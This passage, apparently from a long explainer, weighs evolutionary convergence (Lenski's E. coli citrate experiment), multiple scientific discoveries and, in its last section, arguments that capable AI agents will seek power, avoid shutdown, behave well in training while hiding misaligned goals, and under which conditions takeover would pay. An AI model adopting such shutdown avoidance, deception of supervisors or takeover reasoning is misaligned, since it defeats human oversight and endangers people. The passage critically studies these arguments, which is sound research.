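Gould believed that nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have since done so on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Each lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows back a hundredfold in six or seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw them and compare them with their descendants. *Simulating the host niche* (2026) reports that the experiment has run for more than 80,000 generations.

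The populations have changed in much the same way. All have larger cells and grow faster than the ancestor. Biologists measure their fitness by making them compete with the ancestor. Over 50,000 generations a typical population became about 70% fitter, while two populations typically differ in fitness by only a few percent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), by Blount, Lenski and Losos, reports that many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. The populations also differ in other ways. For example, half of them evolved much higher mutation rates.

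One population diverged much further. The broth contains citrate to help the bacteria take up iron, with about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. When oxygen is present, *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate because it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell.

Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that in January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. The laboratory suspected contamination, so it ended the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. The bacteria were living on citrate, and they had mutations that identified them as members of that population.

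Blount and Lenski considered two explanations. The population might have had a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations might have made citrate use easier to evolve. Replaying evolution from frozen samples could distinguish between these explanations. If the population had been lucky, citrate users should be equally rare whichever sample the replay starts from. If earlier mutations mattered, replays from later samples should produce more citrate users.

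In work published in 2008, the team revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history, all still unable to use citrate, and let them evolve again thousands of times. Over almost three years, Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. It did not appear in any of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or in any of 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Something in the population's history had raised the chance of evolving citrate use, although it was still tiny.

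Later work uncovered much of that history, which Blount recounts in American Scientist. Some of the bacteria leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar, and others evolved to feed on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical cycle, so three successive adaptations to acetate happened to prepare them for citrate. Then, around generation 31,000, a rare mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which switched on the gene for a citrate carrier in the presence of oxygen. Without the third acetate mutation, taking in citrate would have harmed the cell. Some of the other populations had one or both of the first two kinds of mutation, but none had all three.

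Conway Morris accepts that history mattered in this flask but considers the finding "of only parochial relevance". He points out that most other microbes can use citrate and that wild *E. coli* can gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. This is a fair objection to treating citrate use as a rare accident among bacteria in general. But plasmids spread an ability that has already evolved, so acquiring one doesn't count as evolving the ability independently. Conway Morris notes that the plasmids fall into at least two distinct classes, which may mean only two origins.

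Other critics think the experiment made citrate use look harder to evolve than it is. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde cite work in which *E. coli* evolved citrate use within 12 to 100 generations when selected directly for it. Blount and colleagues stress that obtaining such mutants takes prolonged, intense and focused selection. The two findings are compatible, because *E. coli* may evolve citrate use quickly when it has little else to live on, and almost never when its rivals are rapidly getting better at eating glucose.

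Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that start out alike and evolve in the same environment usually improve in similar ways, but they tend to be less alike in particular traits than in overall fitness, and less alike still in individual mutations.

Selection can also make populations more alike after they have diverged. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to maltose, another sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but was much more similar after 1,000 generations. But selection seems less able to erase differences between populations that have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

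In the wild, too, close relatives converge more often than distant ones, partly because they inherited similar genes and developmental systems. So convergence is most common among the lineages where it is the weakest evidence against Gould's view.

### Traits that evolved only once

Catalogues of convergence leave out the lineages that did not converge. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators lived under the same conditions and never evolved them. Without that number, we cannot say how repeatable the result is.

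Blount and colleagues point out that a biologist could just as easily compile a list of one-offs. Theirs includes elephants, chameleons, kiwis, the platypus, the octopus, humans and their extinct relatives, and *Welwitschia*, a plant with only two leaves. They also suggest New Zealand as a test of the idea that life on an Earth-like planet would closely resemble life here. Bats are its only native land mammals. In the absence of others, evolution there produced flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that lives partly on the ground. The ecosystem has little resemblance to any other.

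Traits that seem to have evolved only once need to be interpreted as carefully as those that evolved repeatedly. The octopus is unique as a whole animal, but its camera eye is not, so the number of traits counted as unique depends on how specifically each is described. A trait with one known origin may also have had others. Biologists generally trace mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy, to one event, but Conway Morris thinks later convergence could have erased the signs of others. And a trait that evolved only once may still have been likely to evolve, if the first lineage to evolve it prevented others from doing so.

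Different solutions to the same problem are better evidence about whether a design is necessary than designs that evolved only once. Losos notes that some burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, others with their hind legs and others with their teeth. Woodpeckers reach grubs inside dead wood with a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur, does the same job with chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger, so a beak is not strictly necessary for the task. Birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the parts it had inherited.

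## What do simultaneous inventions by people show?

Social scientists have used repeated inventions to argue for inevitability, much as Gould's critics used the repeated evolution of wings and eyes. In 1922, "Are Inventions Inevitable?" by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Ogburn thought that inventors draw on materials and ideas supplied by their culture. Once a society has boats and steam engines, for example, somebody will try putting a steam engine in a boat. The psychologist Floyd Allport, reviewing Ogburn's theory in *Social Change*, summarized its thesis as the view that a genius achieves what the thought of the age makes inevitable.

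The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several people make independently. On this view, discoveries made only once, called singletons, need a special explanation. Brooke reports that Merton explained them as forestalled multiples, which other scientists would have made if somebody hadn't made them first. Scientists' anxiety about being first suggests that they believe this themselves.

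This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a multiple supports it and a singleton doesn't count against it. Merton had better evidence in the case of the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished when he died. Other people made the same discoveries without seeing his papers. But to judge how typical these rediscoveries are, we would also need to count the lost results that nobody has rediscovered.

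### The calculus

Isaac Newton worked out his version of calculus in 1665 and 1666 but did not publish it at the time. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own in 1675 and published first, in 1684. Both had a general method for finding the slope of a curve, and both saw that finding the area under a curve reverses the process.

Take the curve y = x². Newton imagined x and y as quantities flowing in time, at speeds p and q. After a tiny moment o, x has grown to x + po and y to y + qo, so

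y + qo = (x + po)² = x² + 2xpo + p²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves q = 2xp + p²o. Newton dropped the last term because o is vanishingly small, so the slope q/p is 2x.

Leibniz had no need of time or speed. He took an infinitely small difference in x, called dx, and worked out the matching difference in y:

dy = (x + dx)² − x² = 2x dx + (dx)²

He dropped the (dx)² as negligible beside the other term, so dy/dx is also 2x.

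Newton's and Leibniz's methods give the same answers, as they must if both are correct, but they use different concepts and notation. British mathematicians kept Newton's later dot notation until a group of Cambridge students campaigned for Leibniz's in the early nineteenth century. Modern textbooks usually justify calculus with limits, a nineteenth-century idea that relies on neither Newton's flowing time nor Leibniz's infinitely small differences.

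Newton and Leibniz were also less separate than the usual story suggests. Both had learned from Descartes to describe curves by equations and could build on earlier solutions for particular curves. In 1676 Newton wrote to Leibniz about his own mathematics, and Leibniz saw some of Newton's unpublished papers in London. Newton's supporters later accused Leibniz of plagiarism. Historians generally accept that Leibniz developed the method independently, because his manuscripts from 1675 already contain it.

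Indiana Public Media (2021) concludes that someone would have developed calculus without Newton, because the mathematics that made it possible already existed. That conclusion is safe, since Leibniz developed it independently. It is much less clear what would have happened without the mathematics that Newton and Leibniz shared. By the early sixteenth century, mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, had found infinite series for the sine and cosine, but they did not develop a general method comparable to calculus.

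### Simonton's chance model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offered a different explanation of multiples, building on a suggestion by the historian Derek de Solla Price. If 1,000 scientists each hit on one of 1,000 possible discoveries at random, without hearing about anyone else's work, two or three people will make some of the discoveries and nobody will make others.

The Poisson distribution describes this kind of scatter. If the average number of times people make each discovery is m, the probability that exactly k people make it is

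m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The table gives the results for m = 1, along with the 264 multiples that Merton collected.

| Number of independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | – | – |
| 1 | 36.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
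| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | fewer than 1 | 11 |

About 37% of the possible discoveries never happen, 37% happen once and 26% happen more than once. Historians can study only the 63% that happen, and about 42% of those happen more than once. Yet each of these had a better than one-in-three chance of never happening. Multiple discoveries can therefore be common even when no single discovery is inevitable.

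If m is 5 instead, more than 99% of the discoveries happen, but only about 3% of those are singletons. Anyone who thinks nearly every discovery is inevitable has to explain why singletons are so common. Merton's explanation was that news of a discovery stops other people from making it.

### How well the model fits

Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. In a later test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, the chance theory did best, followed by the zeitgeist theory, which attributes discoveries to the spirit of the age.

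By contrast, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that more discoveries had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. This was true in all four datasets it examined: Merton's cases, the 1,434 cases Simonton collected and two modern datasets. The table helps to reconcile the two findings. Most multiples have only two or three discoverers, so a model that gets those rows nearly right will account for most of the variation. But the Poisson model predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, while Merton had 11.

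We would expect a long tail if some discoveries attract far more people than others. Suppose that 900 obscure possible discoveries have an average of 0.1 discoverers each and 100 prominent ones have an average of 4. About 95 discoveries will be made by two or more people, and about 91 of these multiples will be prominent. Each prominent discovery has a 98% chance of being made, but more than 800 of the obscure ones never are. A list of the multiples would therefore make discovery in general look far more certain than it is.

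Li and colleagues nevertheless take their results as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. The long tail doesn't establish that, and neither does their way of finding modern multiples. They group papers that displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, so the papers in a group always have a common ancestor. They say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model.

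The good fit also doesn't confirm that 37% of discoveries never happen. In 1986 Simonton ran six simulations, which added complications such as communication between scientists and differences in the chance of success. They all produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. That number is the part of the model that bears most directly on inevitability, and it can't be determined from the historical lists.

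### Communication and abandoned work

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed an alternative model, in which each discovery makes a repeat of it less likely because scientists hear the news and turn to something else. Statisticians call this negative contagion. Simonton replied that estimates from three data sets, including Merton's, show a small positive contagion, the opposite of what communication should produce. This is a good reply to the model, but it does not show that communication was unimportant, because differences in how many people pursue each discovery also look like positive contagion in the counts and could hide the effect of news.

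A blog post about repeated mathematical proofs, *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), shows how much the speed of news could matter. Once news of a proof has spread, any later proof no longer counts as independent. Suppose that other researchers would find a certain proof once every ten years on average. If news takes a year to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If news takes a month, the chance is below 1%, so the proof is very unlikely to become a multiple. Yet its discovery is close to inevitable, because without the first researcher there would still be a 99% chance of somebody else finding it within 50 years.

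Historians also miss cases, and Simonton thinks the lists may greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. Under his model, adding missing pairs would make discoveries look less inevitable. The ratio of triples to pairs in Merton's list implies an average of about 0.9 discoverers per possible discovery. If historians had overlooked half of the pairs, the true average would be about 0.4, and the share of discoveries that nobody makes would rise from about 43% to 65%. Accounting for abandoned projects would make discoveries look more inevitable, since a scientist who gives up after hearing of someone else's discovery might otherwise have made it too.

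Some counts err in the other direction by including work that wasn't independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) checked 80 papers and found that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent. The other 30 were cases where the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

*How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, brings together several surveys of whole fields, which avoid the bias towards famous cases. In 1966 about 1.2% of the scientists in one survey said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through on average, and so estimates the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins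 had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that somebody else will make a discovery stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will make it in the next 20 years.

That calculation treats all discoveries alike, but important ones attract more competition. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy guesses that an important discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year. If so, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%.

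Wars and political divisions roughly test what happens when communication fails. After the First World War began, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%, and the topics of papers on the two sides drifted apart. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and no one he asked in America could help, although Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Neither episode is a clean experiment, since countries at war also want different things from their scientists, but the two sides did not just reproduce each other's work.

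### When are two inventions the same?

The economist Jacob Schmookler raised the more basic objection in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that two inventions on a list of multiples often count as the same only because the list describes them broadly. "The calculus" covers both Newton's flowing quantities and Leibniz's infinitely small differences. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) raises a similar doubt about the conservation of energy, another standard example, because the people credited with it may not all have discovered the same thing.

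If inventors agree only on "a machine that sends speech along a wire", we learn little about how the machine had to work. Powell and Mariscal found this problem of specificity in biology.

Some repeated discoveries match in detail. *Re-inventing Willis*, which traces the history of several mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only if people reached the same result in the same way. Two well-known models of how large things grow larger, one by Udny Yule and one by Herbert Simon, count as different because their mathematics differs. Even under this rule, later researchers rediscovered each model at least twice.

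The paper's most striking example is the branching process, a model in which each member of a population leaves a random number of descendants. Mathematicians first described it in the 1840s, and others rediscovered it at least six times over the next hundred years. Francis Galton and Henry Watson used it to study how surnames die out, and David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam used it for nuclear chain reactions.

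These cases answer Schmookler's objection where they apply, but they come from mathematics, where the assumptions of a problem can leave very little freedom in the answer. They are also hard to square with the idea that people make a discovery when the times are ripe. *What's in a name?* points out that this idea doesn't explain why people rediscover something years or decades later.

### The problem and the solution

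Simultaneous inventions are much better evidence that somebody would have solved the problem than that this particular solution was required. When many people are working on a problem and several solve it independently, it is reasonable to think that losing one of them would not have mattered much. Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but little in the details.

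In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is provable. Any correct proof had to reach that conclusion. But each man first had to define a mechanical procedure, and their definitions differed. Church used the lambda calculus, a system for defining and combining functions, while Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing then showed that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. A proof needed some definition of this kind, but it could use one other than Turing's machine.

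Engineering problems usually allow even more designs. According to *The Evolution of Technology*, a car buyer in 1905 could choose steam, electric or petrol power, and three wheels or four. By the early 1970s most of that variety had gone. Steam and electric cars had already carried passengers, so a car doesn't need a petrol engine, though someone who looked only at the later cars might have concluded that it does. The later convergence is evidence that petrol cars did better under the conditions of the time, including the fuel and batteries then available. When batteries improved, manufacturers went back to selling electric cars in large numbers.

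## Does instrumental convergence show that capable agents will seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an intermediate (or instrumental) goal is a means to it. Unlike convergence arguments about eyes, calculus and cars, which start from things that happened, this argument starts from agents that nobody has built.

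The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's convergent goals as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The reasoning is that whether an agent's goal is to fetch coffee or to make paperclips, it will fail if somebody switches it off first. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that power has little explicit role in either paper, but that many of the proposed goals are ways of getting or keeping it.

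Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together they suggest that even a superintelligent machine built only to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, which might include people.

The "several sources" in this argument are possible goals. They converge only in the sense that someone has considered them and judged the same means useful for each. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller doesn't know whether aliens built it to make cars or computers, but can still reason about what efficient manufacturing would involve. The traveller has seen only one structure and is imagining the range of purposes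 it might serve.

Copying and common ancestry therefore can't explain the agreement, and there is no effective number of cases to estimate. The argument is closer to Levins's robustness analysis, because it assumes throughout that the agent is rational and varies only the agent's goals. A result that followed for every possible goal would be better evidence than any number of observed cases. But the thesis covers only "a wide range" of goals, so its strength depends on which goals are included and how likely each one is.

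### Counting over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, partly because critics suspected that fears of power-seeking machines came from treating machines like people. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the chance of each possible next state.

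A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. Usually a discount makes later rewards count for less. Without a discount, only the long-run average matters, so a policy's value depends only on the state or loop of states in which the agent ends up.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to a single end state, Off. Staying on lets the agent choose among three end states, A, B and C. It remains forever in whichever end state it reaches. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but we don't know which state has which reward.

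There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. The optimal policy goes to the state with reward 4. That state is Off in 6 of the assignments and A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three-quarters of all assignments.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown best, exchanging Off's reward with that of A, B or C makes staying on best. Each such assignment therefore has three counterparts that make staying on best, whatever the four different rewards are. If an agent that stays on can reach n end states, staying on is best in n/(n + 1) of assignments, which is 99.9% for 1,000 states.

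Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of one reward function its orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the action as favour the alternative. They proved results of this kind for a large class of environments, including many in which shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave.

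They also defined "power" as the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from a given state, not counting the reward for already being there. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only Off's own reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that has stayed on can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4.

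More power in this sense isn't always better. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three end states and has a power of 3/4, while another gives access to only two of them and has a power of 2/3. The second route is still the better first move for two-thirds of goals, because the first is a detour for those goals.

This kind of power is the ability to reach many outcomes, and the theorem doesn't require anyone else to lose it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They also caution that training rarely produces optimal policies and that their results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power.

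### What the count leaves out

The count depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states and staying on led to three others, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 75% of assignments. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown would then imply that most would enter Dreamland.

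Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would treat all nine states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the original result about shutdown loses its support. I think the second possibility is right. The three-to-one majority is then partly an artefact of how the states are counted, since the agent's goals determine which differences between states matter.

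The count also gives every assignment equal weight, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose training made each of the 6 assignments under which shutdown is optimal nine times as likely as each of the other 18. The chance that staying on is optimal would fall from 75% to 25%, even though the environment and the theorem stayed the same. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that good rewards may be hard to specify.

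Thorstad gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but hardly affects the chance that he would commit a crime.

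Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them at random. Training constrains only the rewards of states the agent visited. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or carry on, and can't get back to any state it visited in training. The swapping argument applies again, because exchanging rewards among unvisited states doesn't change how the agent would have behaved in training.

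In their version, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent gives enough weight to the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the share is again at least three-quarters, however well the agent behaved in training.

The result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that no reward is negative. Its most doubtful assumption is that the rewards of unfamiliar states are drawn at random, and one of Krakovna and Kramar's own examples counts against it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but that goal clearly came from its training. If training had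 left the rewards of unfamiliar states to chance, we would have had no reason to expect the agent to run to the end.

CoinRun therefore supports a different worry, that training can produce an unintended goal which nobody notices until circumstances change. We need empirical evidence, rather than counting, to learn how often such a goal would favour avoiding shutdown.

### Do trained agents optimise?

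Another objection is that real agents don't follow optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. One decision-maker they use as an example takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't maximise anything, yet it picks B for five of the six settings. A rule that picks A whatever the number isn't retargetable, so the paper's result doesn't cover it.

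This answers the objection about optimality. But the result still gives every setting equal weight, so it has the same problem with training as the original theorem.

Turner also came to doubt the original emphasis on optimal policies. A fellow researcher had objected that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so we can learn little from it about the agents that training produces. At the time, Turner answered that we can rule out some behaviour without knowing the best policy. An amateur can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but can be confident that he won't allow a checkmate in two moves.

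Turner later conceded the point and called the failure to listen a serious error. He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about the goals an agent uses internally when it plans, but not about the rewards its developers use in training. Anyone applying the theorems to a trained model therefore has to show first that the model plans towards a goal, and then say which goals it is likely to have.

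### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

Thorstad argues that the debate runs together three claims:

- Goal realisation: power would make many agents more likely to achieve their final goals.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

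Money would help most people get what they want, but it doesn't follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer would try to rule the world. Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves in a single sentence from the claim that some things would help most agents achieve their goals to the claim that many agents would pursue them. The argument for catastrophe needs the further claim that agents would try to take over the world.

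The example of the coffee and the paperclips supports only the first claim. The theorem of Turner and colleagues supports the second within its model, where an optimal agent does whatever its rewards favour. A reward function can include scruples, so they don't refute the theorem. But the theorem gives equal weight to a reward function that favours harming people and one that favours helping them, which assumes much of what the second claim has to show about real agents.

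The theorem doesn't establish the third claim. Thorstad notes that avoiding shutdown would explain why an agent already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to take over. Keeping options open also doesn't require disempowering people. Disempowering them might remove options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with.

A more direct defence of the third claim is that developers will build agents with the wrong goals, and that these goals will lead to takeover. Thorstad replies that an agent that cared slightly too much about green tea would also have a wrong goal. The argument works only if agents give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything. The known failures are much smaller. For example, one agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over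 its head.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a larger failure, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it rejected the plan for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that a capable machine would misunderstand such an instruction, but weaker evidence about how it would behave, because a model can answer a question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

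*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect that difference. Suppose an agent with a broad, misaligned goal knows that supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well during training and earn high rewards, which will reinforce its misaligned goal. Once it detects that training is over, it will seek power more openly. If this is right, we can infer little about an agent's goals from its good behaviour in training. But the argument assumes that the agent already has a misaligned goal and understands its own training, so it does more to explain how such a goal could survive than how it would arise.

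Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* divides Bostrom's argument into two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and the second is that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire such resources. Whether the second premise is true depends on what "promotes" means.

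On the natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin asks what we should compare that likelihood with. Suppose a job applicant, Artie, is certain to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and will write to one if he doesn't write to the other. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but he would be just as certain to get it if he didn't write to the head, because he would then write to the dean. So if we compare the action with what would happen otherwise, writing to the head doesn't promote his goal.

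Sharadin solves this by treating every such claim as a comparison. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. The claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until an alternative is specified. For a machine that calculates digits of pi, seizing every computer on Earth may well be better than doing nothing. Whether it is better than continuing the calculation depends on the time, the risks and the likely response. Sharadin also thinks that reasons of this kind, if they exist, are usually very weak.

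Defenders of instrumental convergence can say that an agent would prefer more resources to fewer if it gave up nothing to get them. This is plausible for nearly any goal, but real agents can rarely get resources without giving something up.

### Agents with random goals

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis with a more general model. An agent faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and it chooses the lottery with the highest expected value according to its goals. The goals are random in that each outcome is equally likely to be one the agent likes. Every pattern of likes and dislikes is possible except complete indifference.

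An option is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. Tarsney then compares options by four definitions of power:

| One option gives more power than another if | Result for a random agent |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strictly convergent |
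| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Absolutely convergent |
| It offers more once we relabel the outcomes | Weakly convergent only |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | Strictly convergent |

The second definition fits an all-purpose resource such as money or computing power. If an agent can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, it can always do better, whatever its preferences are.

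Survival roughly fits the first definition. A dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, while a living agent can choose that lottery or others. Tarsney admits that this idealises the choice, since most real options close off some possibilities while opening others.

The third definition fails to give a strict preference because relabelling doesn't account for what the agent can reach. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), in that order, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more lotteries after relabelling. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down, so each choice is equally likely.

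Many pairs of options can't be ranked, because which one is better depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees success, over the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

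Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. So the thesis is true but often useless for predicting a particular decision. It is most informative about agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any of these agents than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is much less informative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

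Gallow also gives an agent random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. If the agent makes only one decision, between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects its life or brings it resources. With three or more actions, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance.

The bias comes from averaging. An action with two equally likely results may combine one the agent loves with one it hates, so its expected value is usually middling. If the agent's liking for each result follows the same bell curve, this expected value varies only about 71% as much as that of an action with one certain result. The certain action is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three actions, the agent chooses the certain one with a probability of about 38%, and the others with probabilities of about 33%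 and 29%. This bias is small, and it doesn't clearly favour survival, because staying alive may leave more to chance than dying if the agent is highly disruptive.

Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. The second is close to what Turner and colleagues found, and it explains why the two results are compatible. In the example above, staying on was optimal three-quarters of the time because it led to a choice among three states. If it had led to only one, it would have been optimal half the time. But Gallow doesn't accept that having more choices later amounts to having resources or power in the ordinary sense.

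The bias towards keeping one's desires supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, but even that is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### When taking power pays

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument for catastrophe Thorstad criticises, has since described when it would be rational for an AI to take over the world. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider takeover among its options. It must also care about some result in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, taking over the world wouldn't help somebody who wants coffee in the next five minutes.

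Even then, takeover has to beat the best peaceful alternative. If p is the AI's chance of success, takeover pays only if

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of the best peaceful option

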